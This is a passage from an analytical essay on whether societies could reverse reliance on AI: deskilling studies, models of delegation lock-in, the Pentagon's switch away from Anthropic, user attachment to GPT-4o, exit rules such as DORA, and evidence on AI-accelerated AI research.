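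The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, so the study could not show whether they would recover without it. A Norwegian trial came closer to testing this. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. It measured how often they found a growth at least 5 mm across. For the six experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3% before AI to 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, though the difference almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Neither change was statistically significant.

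Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade once the AI is gone. But they never tested the doctors without AI during the middle phase, so they cannot tell whether the doctors lost skill and recovered it or never lost it. The experienced doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, and perhaps they hardly relied on it. Given the statistical uncertainty, the results for this group do not rule out a fall to about 23%.

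Other colonoscopy studies are also reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later detected more adenomas without it. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline, although Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over that long anyway. In all of these studies the doctor still steered the camera and looked at the screen, whereas an AI system that did the whole examination would leave the doctor with no practice.

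Airline pilots have used that kind of automation for decades. Park and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Casner and Schooler as finding that 38% of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness (knowing where the aircraft is and what it is about to do) after long use of the autopilot. The pilots' manual skills declined little. Casner and Schooler studied what pilots think about while automation flies the aircraft, so some of the failures may be due more to wandering attention than to lost skill.

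Park and colleagues treat that 38% as a 38% loss of ability, which is a strong assumption because a pilot can fail a test after only a small decline. If the pass mark is 70, a pilot whose score falls from 75 to 69 fails after losing only 8% of that score.

### The enrichment paradox

Park and colleagues used these studies to build a mathematical model of how people could permanently lose a skill. In the model, better AI destabilises human skill. They named the model after a paradox in ecology, in which giving prey more food can destabilise both the prey and its predators.

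*H* is human skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. *K* is the AI's ability as a fraction of a human expert's. The model consists of two equations, for the speed at which skill changes and the speed at which delegation changes:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

The first equation describes how people learn and forget skills. They learn only from the tasks they still do, represented by the factor 1 − *D*. They learn faster if they already know something, and more slowly as they approach mastery. They forget in proportion to how much they delegate. In the second equation, delegation grows when the AI is better than the people, and also when other people delegate (*D̄* is the average level of delegation). The Greek letters set the speeds of these changes, except for ε, a small number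 that lets people with no skill start learning again.

When *K* is below 1, the model has two stable states, one in which people have full skill and delegate nothing, and one in which they have no skill and delegate everything. The same people with the same AI can end up in either state, depending on how much they delegate at first. For example, with Park and colleagues' basic settings (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) and an AI with *K* = 0.7, people with a skill of 0.9 who start by delegating 10% of their tasks will delegate less and less, and their skill will rise. If they start by delegating 30%, they will delegate more and more, and their skill will fall.

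People with almost no skill relearn slowly because relearning depends on existing skill. With ε at 0.01 and no AI, people with a skill level of zero learn about 25 times more slowly than people at 0.5. Park and colleagues conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

Park and colleagues' own equation does not support this. If the AI disappears completely, skill takes about 92 units of time to rise from zero to half its full level. (The paper gives about 2,000 in one place and 78 in another.) At the same settings, people who delegate everything take about 154 units to fall from full skill to 1%, so regaining half the skill is faster than losing nearly all of it. For individuals, who remember a surprising amount of what they once learned, they use a larger ε, and recovery takes only 28 units.

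The second equation gives a better reason to expect a trap. People who try to relearn a skill will keep going back to the AI as long as it is available and better than a beginner.

### Is there a threshold at 0.85?

In the model, human skill collapses when AI reaches about 85% of expert ability (*K* = 0.85). Park and colleagues ran 50 simulations at each of 50 values of *K*, each with 100 people over 200 steps. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while *K* was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95.

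In the equations themselves, unlike in the simulation, the skilled state remains stable until *K* reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to random fluctuations in the simulation, which can push people across the boundary between the two states. But the starting point may matter just as much. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks, so an AI at 0.85 is better than most of them from the first step. When Park and colleagues started the equations at a skill of 0.95 and 2% delegation, skill stayed near 1 for every *K* below 1. The simulation's threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they changed the model's speeds and the range of tasks the AI could do, but they did not vary the starting skill in those tests.

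If the threshold of 0.85 is real, AI crossed it some time ago. Park and colleagues estimated *K* by dividing models' scores on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law by the scores of human experts. This gave 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. They warn that test scores may exaggerate real ability, and that adjusting for a disputed bar exam result would lower GPT-4 to 0.83. Either way, the later models are well past the threshold. No obvious collapse has followed, but this does not refute their model, because a step in the simulation has no fixed length in weeks or years.

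The paper's main test against real data uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The average for OECD countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. With only three adjustable numbers, the model accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries. But Park and colleagues fitted only the first equation, using internet adoption in each country in place of delegation. If delegation is fixed at any level below 100%, that equation has only one stable level of skill, so fitting it to the scores cannot show whether there are two stable levels. The scores also decline gradually, which much simpler models predict as well, and the most recent scores are from 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

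Park and colleagues accept that the threshold is a hypothesis and that existing evidence does not support the model's structure. Researchers could test it by letting groups of workers rely on AI for different lengths of time, then taking it away and measuring their unaided work every month. If the model is right, the workers who lost the most skill will improve slowly at first and then faster. If they improve fastest at the start, or are soon back to normal, the model's account of relearning is wrong. The Norwegian trial is too mild a test because none of its doctors came close to losing all their skill.

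Researchers could test the threshold by comparing similar workplaces whose AI tools differ in quality. A sudden drop in unaided skill at a tool quality of around 0.85 would support the model, while a steady decline would count against it. If the model is right, workplaces with the same tool but different initial skill should also diverge, some towards independence and others towards complete reliance.

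### Why people might not return

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, modeled the difficulty of going back more directly. People in the model occasionally compare their results with a colleague's and tend to copy whoever is doing better. An expert's unaided work is worth 1, other people's unaided work is worth their skill level, and work done with AI is worth *b*.

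A population of experts takes up AI only if *b* is above 1. Once everyone relies on AI and has lost the skill, the first person to give it up does poor work at first, improves with practice, and may well return to AI. The population goes back to unaided work only if each person who gives up AI persuades more than one other to do the same before returning to it. With Lambiotte's usual settings, this requires *b* to fall below 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, the population continues with or without AI, whichever it was already doing (hysteresis). If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold for going back to unaided work rises to 0.49. The speed of forgetting does not affect this threshold.

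Forgetting does affect how quickly people become trapped. Lambiotte simulated a temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, that raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2 and then ended. When the advantage lasted 15 units of time, the population went back to its old habits, but when it lasted 17, the population stayed on AI for the rest of the simulation. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the limit is roughly four months. By then, a regulator that could only end the low prices would have passed its point of no return.

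Populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill went in opposite directions, because skill counted about three times as much towards a return if it belonged to someone still working without AI. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) also reports two stable states in a closely related model. Lock-in weakens in that model when people change their habits less often, because those still working without AI have longer to relearn.

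*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026) treats the use of language models like an infection. In this account, people move between not using them, using them and depending on them. Beyond a critical threshold, a small rise in use can bring a rapid shift to dependence and an abrupt loss of competence. The Russian technology magazine Computerra covered the paper that September under the headline "Point of no return" (Zalavskaya, 2026, *Точка невозврата*).

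These models give similar results partly because they share assumptions. In all of them, people pick up AI use from one another and lose ability by using it. Lambiotte did not calibrate the thresholds against data. The models show how a trap could work, but the colonoscopy trials are better evidence of how much skill people lose.

A group can also get stuck because nobody wants to check the AI's work. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person acts sensibly for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose that in a team of ten, each person's careful checking takes them three hours a week and saves every member, including them, one hour. If all ten check, each gains seven hours. But anyone who stops saves three hours and loses only one, so everyone has a reason to stop, and if they all do, nobody gains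 anything. Hila argues that communication and institutional rules can prevent this, and regards such states as stable but not permanent.

### Practising without AI

The obvious remedy is to make people do some of the work themselves. Park and colleagues simulated this with an AI at 0.9. Without any rule, average skill ended at 0.16. One day in five without AI raised it to 0.31, which is 92% higher, as the paper correctly reports, but still less than a third of full ability. Two days in five raised it to 0.53. Unreliable AI also helped, because people had to do some of the work themselves. When the AI failed a quarter of the time, skill ended at 0.35 instead of 0.13.

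The US Federal Aviation Administration has advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when the workload is low. Park and colleagues cite this advice in support of practice rules, but give no measurements of its effect on pilots' skills.

How people use AI the rest of the time probably matters too. The experiments with students and with fractions both suggest that hints do less harm than answers. In Lambiotte's model, though, tools that keep users thinking only delay the trap, while training people who want to give up AI makes it easier to get out. If the model is right, an employer who wants to be able to stop using AI might do better to spend money on retraining than on a more demanding chatbot.

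Practice takes time, and a company that sets aside one day in five for it may lose business to one that does not. A rule for a whole profession would spread that burden more evenly. The rule need not cover every skill. Few people would want to give up calculators. People who stop doing one task can also get better at another, although Park and colleagues expect that benefit to shrink as AI learns to do both. Not everyone has to practise. The hospital that needs 16 schedulers and can wait a year could keep just four in practice, as long as they do the work often enough to teach it.

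## Dependence on suppliers, infrastructure and investment

A hospital whose schedulers can still do the work without AI could stop using it altogether. Most organisations that are unhappy with a model just want to switch to another company's AI. Even switching can be hard if they have built their software around the model, if there are few other suppliers, or if their users are attached to it. A government that wants less AI also has to deal with people who have already invested in it.

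### What it costs to change supplier

Switching costs are the money, time and disruption involved in moving from one supplier to another. Suppose a firm pays $1 million a year for an AI model, and moving to an equally good one would cost $600,000 in rewritten software and retraining. If the firm plans three years ahead, a rival has to charge at least $200,000 a year less for the firm to recover that cost. The present supplier can therefore charge almost $200,000 a year more than its rivals without losing the customer.

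Swapping one AI model for another can be quicker than the other work a replacement requires. Other programs may depend on the old model, security staff have to approve the new one, and users have to learn which of its answers to distrust. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to the defence software company Palantir called the swap itself simple on a military network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one made different ones.

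A firm that wrote all its own software can decide by itself to change models, but one that bought its software needs the seller to change them too, and the seller may depend on other companies.

### The Pentagon stops using Claude

The US military's break with Anthropic in 2026 tested its dependence on an AI supplier. Anthropic's Claude had been the first model approved for classified military networks, and the company had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. The Pentagon then demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Before the break, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) quoted an official as saying that there would have to be "an orderly replacement".

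On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the military six months to do so. A 6 March memo set a 180-day limit, which also covered contractors' work for the Pentagon. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant exceptions. These were limited to critical national security work with "no viable alternative", and applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

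Many people expected replacing Claude to be slow. The head of one contractor told Air Force Times (2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, because people had used Claude to create many of its workflows. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others delayed the switch, either because they were still using Claude to automate their work or because they expected the two sides to settle.

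The deadline also slipped. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), it moved from 27 August, six months after Hegseth's announcement, to 2 September under the March memo and then to 29 September under an almost identical memo in April. The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May. Contractors also had trouble working out what to remove, since a program bought from one company may rely on Claude through another. General Atomics' *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) passed the order on to the company's suppliers and told them to review all their contracts with the company.

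The Pentagon's move off Anthropic's tools still went faster than the contractor had predicted. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said the move was about 90% complete and that Maven had changed over months earlier (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The reversal therefore took a little over seven months, and the Pentagon missed Hegseth's original date by less than six weeks.

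Civilian agencies hardly stopped using Anthropic's products. A court suspended Trump's order on 26 March, and the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases across the government, put the products back on its lists. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that the Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July. Even the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model during the ban, although parts of the agency lost access to a later version in June (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026).

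On the whole, the Pentagon's experience shows that a customer can replace an AI supplier, at least if the customer is powerful and has several good alternatives. OpenAI signed a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Kahn described the military's Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an agent that carries out tasks by itself, which probably made it easier to remove. Michael called the change "great" and reported that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT, but he had led the fight with Anthropic and so had a strong reason to present the change as a success. Nobody seems to have published the total cost.

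The Pentagon also replaced one AI model with others, so its success is little evidence that it could do without AI. The next replacement may be harder. One official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. The department eventually wants to offer these features, and each would have to be rebuilt if it replaced the AI again.

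The courts may still overturn the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. A federal appeals court upheld it two to one in September (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority accepted that the military had reason to fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, so dependence on a supplier was part of the case for dropping that supplier. Anthropic asked for a new hearing in October, and Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

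### When everyone has the same supplier

Michael regretted that the Pentagon had relied on a single model. A customer can correct that mistake by contracting with other suppliers, but only if there are any. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate the cost rises tenfold in about two years and eight months, and few companies can keep paying it.

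The remaining suppliers also need spare computers. If a supplier with a share *s* of the market fails, the others have to expand by

*s* / (1 − *s*)

to serve all of its customers. For a supplier with 10% of the market, that is 11%. For one with a third it is 50%, and for one with 60% it is 150%, which would mean building data centres for years. No single customer can fix this. It would take investors willing to pay for capacity that mostly stands idle, a competition authority willing to break up the largest supplier, or enough organisations able to run open-weight models themselves.

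In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company said it would disable both models for all customers (DiMolfetta 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Because there are so few suppliers, an order to one company can affect customers who had no part in the dispute.

The effects of such a sudden loss are easier to measure in ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers needed repair by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and its chief executive estimated the cost at $500 million. Parametrix, which insures companies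 against cloud failures, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Ten days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the affected software was running again.

The airlines and hospitals depended on CrowdStrike, since they had nothing else to use during the outage. The outage is weaker evidence about whether customers could switch to another supplier, because hardly any tried. CrowdStrike kept about 97% of its subscription revenue in the following months, perhaps because leaving was too much trouble, or perhaps because customers thought any security company could make the same mistake.

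The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it installed the replacements, but an organisation whose supplier fails suddenly has to manage without the model until it can replace it. If replacement takes seven months and the organisation can operate for only ten days without a model, it passed its point of no return before the failure, when it let the replacement time exceed the time it could operate without one.

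### Users who want the old model back

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, which took two attempts, is a test of users' attachment to the model. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI changed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

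Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% described an emotional bond with it. One user who ran a creative business with the model's help called the loss "a huge blow". Lai also found that people who complained of being forced to change were more likely to frame the change as a matter of users' rights. However, the posts came from 381 accounts, and people who did not mind the change had little reason to post.

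OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying customers had needed more time to move their work and had liked GPT-4o's warmth. It made the next versions of GPT-5 friendlier and easier to customise. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, by which time only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported more protests, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

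The 0.1% figure understates the attachment. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so most users could not have chosen it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. With hundreds of millions of people on ChatGPT, 0.1% would be hundreds of thousands of people.

Still, attachment delayed the withdrawal by only six months. OpenAI needed a replacement that most users would accept, and time for them to get used to it, but it did not need their consent. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, points out that OpenAI still offered programmers a fixed version of GPT-4o from November 2024, but no fixed copy of the later version that people had been talking to in ChatGPT. Users who miss that later version can only ask OpenAI to bring it back, which it could presumably do if it kept the weights.

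A government that wanted to withdraw a whole class of models, such as those designed for companionship, would have a harder time than OpenAI, which could offer its customers a newer and fairly similar model. The government would have no replacement to offer, and users could vote against it.

### Money already committed

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that level, the commitments would equal about 13 years of revenue. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, the company would take in that much in two years. It would struggle to meet the commitments if it stopped growing.

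Investors will fight limits on AI harder once they have spent their money, although in principle that spending is no reason to go on, since they cannot get it back either way. Suppose an investor plans to spend $10 billion on a data centre that should earn $1.5 billion a year. If the government announces limits on AI before construction starts, the investor can put the money into something else and loses little. If the limits come afterwards and halve the earnings, the investor loses $750 million a year, and it becomes worth spending much of that on lobbyists.

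Other companies are counting on income from Anthropic's spending commitments, and some of them will have borrowed to build what they promised. To slow down by agreement, Anthropic would need its suppliers' consent, and they might need their lenders' consent. How tightly these commitments bind Anthropic depends largely on the contracts. If cancelling cost 10% of the total, Anthropic could get out for about $90 billion, a huge sum but a far smaller constraint than the full $895 billion. A law that forbade the work might release the company from some contracts altogether.

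Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Croy complained about this cost of flexibility in Collingridge's advice. A company that rents computers by the month stays free to stop, but it pays more than a rival that signs for ten years.

The economy as a whole depends less on AI investment than headlines suggest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money goes on imports, so foreign manufacturers would bear part of the loss if building stopped. A government could probably cope with losing 0.6% of GDP. It would find it harder to overcome opposition from the companies, shareholders and building workers who would lose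 most, as governments found with the manufacturers of asbestos and leaded petrol.

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes a possible feedback loop. Finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes AI more capable, and the hope that capable AI will raise productivity attracts more finance. Herrera warns that regulators may respond too late to change the direction. The account is conceptual and includes no data on the strength of these links.

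A good reply from history is that investment booms collapse whatever their backers want. British companies never built about a third of the railways that Parliament authorised during the railway mania of the 1840s. Between March 2000 and October 2002 the Nasdaq share index fell by 78%, and telephone companies had far more optical fibre than they could use. In both cases investors had plenty of money and political allies.

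Buildings and chips also have other uses. CoreWeave, now a large AI cloud company, began by mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum on graphics chips. Ethereum stopped using mining in 2022, so miners had to find another use for their chips or sell them. Owners of AI chips could turn to weather forecasting or engineering simulations, though probably at much lower prices, because AI now accounts for so much of the demand. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, so the commitment also lapses unless someone keeps reinvesting.

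This reply is more convincing about the money than about the technology. People kept travelling by train after the railway crash of the 1840s, and they used the internet far more after 2002 than before, partly because cheap fibre was already in the ground. A crash would weaken the lobby against limits on AI and might give a government its best chance to impose them, but it could also leave behind many cheap chips that would help people keep using AI.

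### Rules that require a way out

Financial regulators have worried about suppliers for years, and some of their rules now cover AI that banks rent. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. A firm must show that it could leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its customers. Its plan must identify alternatives and explain how it would move its data to another supplier or back in-house, and the firm must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must also oblige the supplier to continue the service during a transition period.

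The EU Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud suppliers to offer contracts that let customers in any industry leave with at most two months' notice, followed by a transition of up to 30 days. A supplier that considers a 30-day transition technically impossible has to justify this and may take up to seven months, about as long as the Pentagon needed. From January 2027 suppliers may not charge for switching. Customers can take their data but have no right to the supplier's model, and the Act does not speed up retraining or security approvals.

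Britain's regime for critical third parties, in force since January 2025, also regulates suppliers, but only those that the Treasury designates because their failure could threaten the financial system. A designated company has to test whether it could keep its services going through severe disruption and send regulators a self-assessment every year. It also needs arrangements for ending a service in an orderly way, including returning customers' data. A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any companies, and a committee of MPs urged it to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026.

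There is little evidence that such rules work. In early 2024, before the Data Act required it, Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers to move their data. Yet Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed supplier in a year. Some of the rest may be content with their supplier, but so little switching means that very few exit plans are ever tested in practice.

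The British bank TSB had years to prepare its move off the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. It chose the date itself, and its old supplier was still in business. Even so, when it moved in April 2018, the data arrived safely but the new system failed, and many of its 5.2 million customers could not use their accounts properly. TSB needed until December to return to normal, paid £32.7 million in compensation, and was later fined £48.65 million.

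Even a well-tested plan for switching suppliers covers only one firm. If fifty banks all plan to move to the same rival supplier, each can pass its own test, but they can still all fail if they need to move at the same time. The standard register that firms keep under DORA has a field for the alternative supplier, so regulators could at least count how many banks list the same one.

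## AI that speeds up AI research

The Pentagon took about seven months to replace one AI supplier, and Sweden took four years to move its traffic to the other side of the road. Both could take that long because the problem changed little in the meantime. If AI systems are doing the research that improves them, the problem may change a great deal while a government is still working to restrain AI.

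Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Many people who worry about AI place the decisive point of no return here. If AI improves faster and faster while parliaments and treaty negotiators work at about their usual speed, the time left to correct a mistake could become shorter than the time they need. Whoever is ahead when this starts might stay ahead permanently. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

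### The condition for acceleration

Better AI does more research in a day, but the easy discoveries come first, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up only if the first effect outweighs the second. Forethought has modelled this for the case where AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, so only the software improves. The software's efficiency doubles when the same computers can do twice as much with it, including twice as much research.

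Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. For efficiency to double once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the AI now does that research twice as fast. So each doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If *r* is 1.2, this comes to 0.89, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, it comes to 1.19, and progress slows down. At exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

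Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings then take a little over three years if *r* is 1.2, and more than twelve years if *r* is 0.8. If *r* is 2, the formula implies an unlimited number of doublings within 21 months. That cannot happen, because there must be some limit to what software can get out of a computer, and *r* has to fall as the software approaches that limit.

Suppose nobody could control the AI after ten doublings, and a government needs two years to pass and enforce a law that would stop it. If *r* is 1.2, the government has to start within 14 months of AI taking over the research, when only two or three of the ten doublings have happened. If *r* is 0.8, the government can wait ten years, until after the ninth doubling. If *r* is 2, it has to start about four months before AI takes over the research.

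The government would have trouble telling the first two cases apart in time. The first two doublings take 11 months if *r* is 1.2 and 13 months if it is 0.8, a difference that a single late product launch could hide. The government could use AI to work faster, and AI could speed up AI safety research. But much of the two years is spent on consultations, votes and court cases, which are slow mostly because people want a say in them.

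### How large is r?

Researchers estimate *r* from past data by comparing how much research went into a kind of software with how much more efficient it became. Estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models give considerable weight to values above 1, but they are uncertain enough to include values below 1 too. Measures of research effort are poor. Companies also bought more computers while they hired more researchers, so it is hard to tell from the record what extra research would achieve on the same computers.

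Forethought's model uses values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At the lowest value, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at the highest, about 60% as long. Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that fully automated research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years in one, but these estimates are no more reliable than the guess about *r*.

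### What could hold research back

An AI that does AI research still has to test its ideas, usually by training a model, and that takes computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how far researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They can in one version of the analysis, but in another, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, extra researchers are of little use without extra computing power. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone is possible under the first result and unlikely under the second.

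People who expect acceleration reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments each year. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they need models as large as the newest ones, the saving disappears as those models grow.

Some tasks may also be much harder to automate than others. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has argued that much faster coding may speed up research far less than one would expect, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project is only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double its speed.

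Early evidence suggests that the hard part for AI agents is deciding what to try. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers is a very small sample. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen also answers no for now, based on early evidence from a different test by Epoch AI.

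Even with a bottleneck, AI research may still speed up dangerously. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research could become at most ten times faster. At that limit, a law that took two years to pass would come after twenty years' worth of progress at the old pace.

### How much faster research has become

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on a new model, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's research from AI, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The model scored above the company's usual trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

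The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be a major factor in keeping progress at its old pace without speeding it up. The difference may also reflect the setting, since a lab has reason to sound impressive in an interview and cautious in a safety report. Kavukcuoglu was also using "recursive self-improvement" loosely, to mean AI that helps scientists design and train its successors.

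METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. For the assessment, Anthropic let METR's staff spend eleven weeks there between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. The main estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

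Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has started, but it is little help in estimating *r*. A company that gives its staff much better tools can double its pace once and then stay at that new pace. The acceleration in Forethought's model would appear as repeated doublings, each quicker than the last, which a single year of data cannot show.

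OpenAI's published figures on effort are harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI said the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents. Yet according to the newsletter The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed human intervention. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had more computers to run them on.

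In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold for coverage under California's 2025 law on frontier AI. A government that watches only for enormous training runs could therefore miss much of the progress. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limits on it might slow the search for better algorithms even if they did not stop anyone from using the algorithms already found.

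### Models that outsiders have not seen

A company can use a new model in its own research months before the public hears of it, so someone who follows only public releases may see the acceleration late or not at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that one could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that there was a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. That argument no longer works once the unreleased models are added to the chart.

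A company's official reports can leave outsiders with the wrong impression. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's best estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just under 2, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

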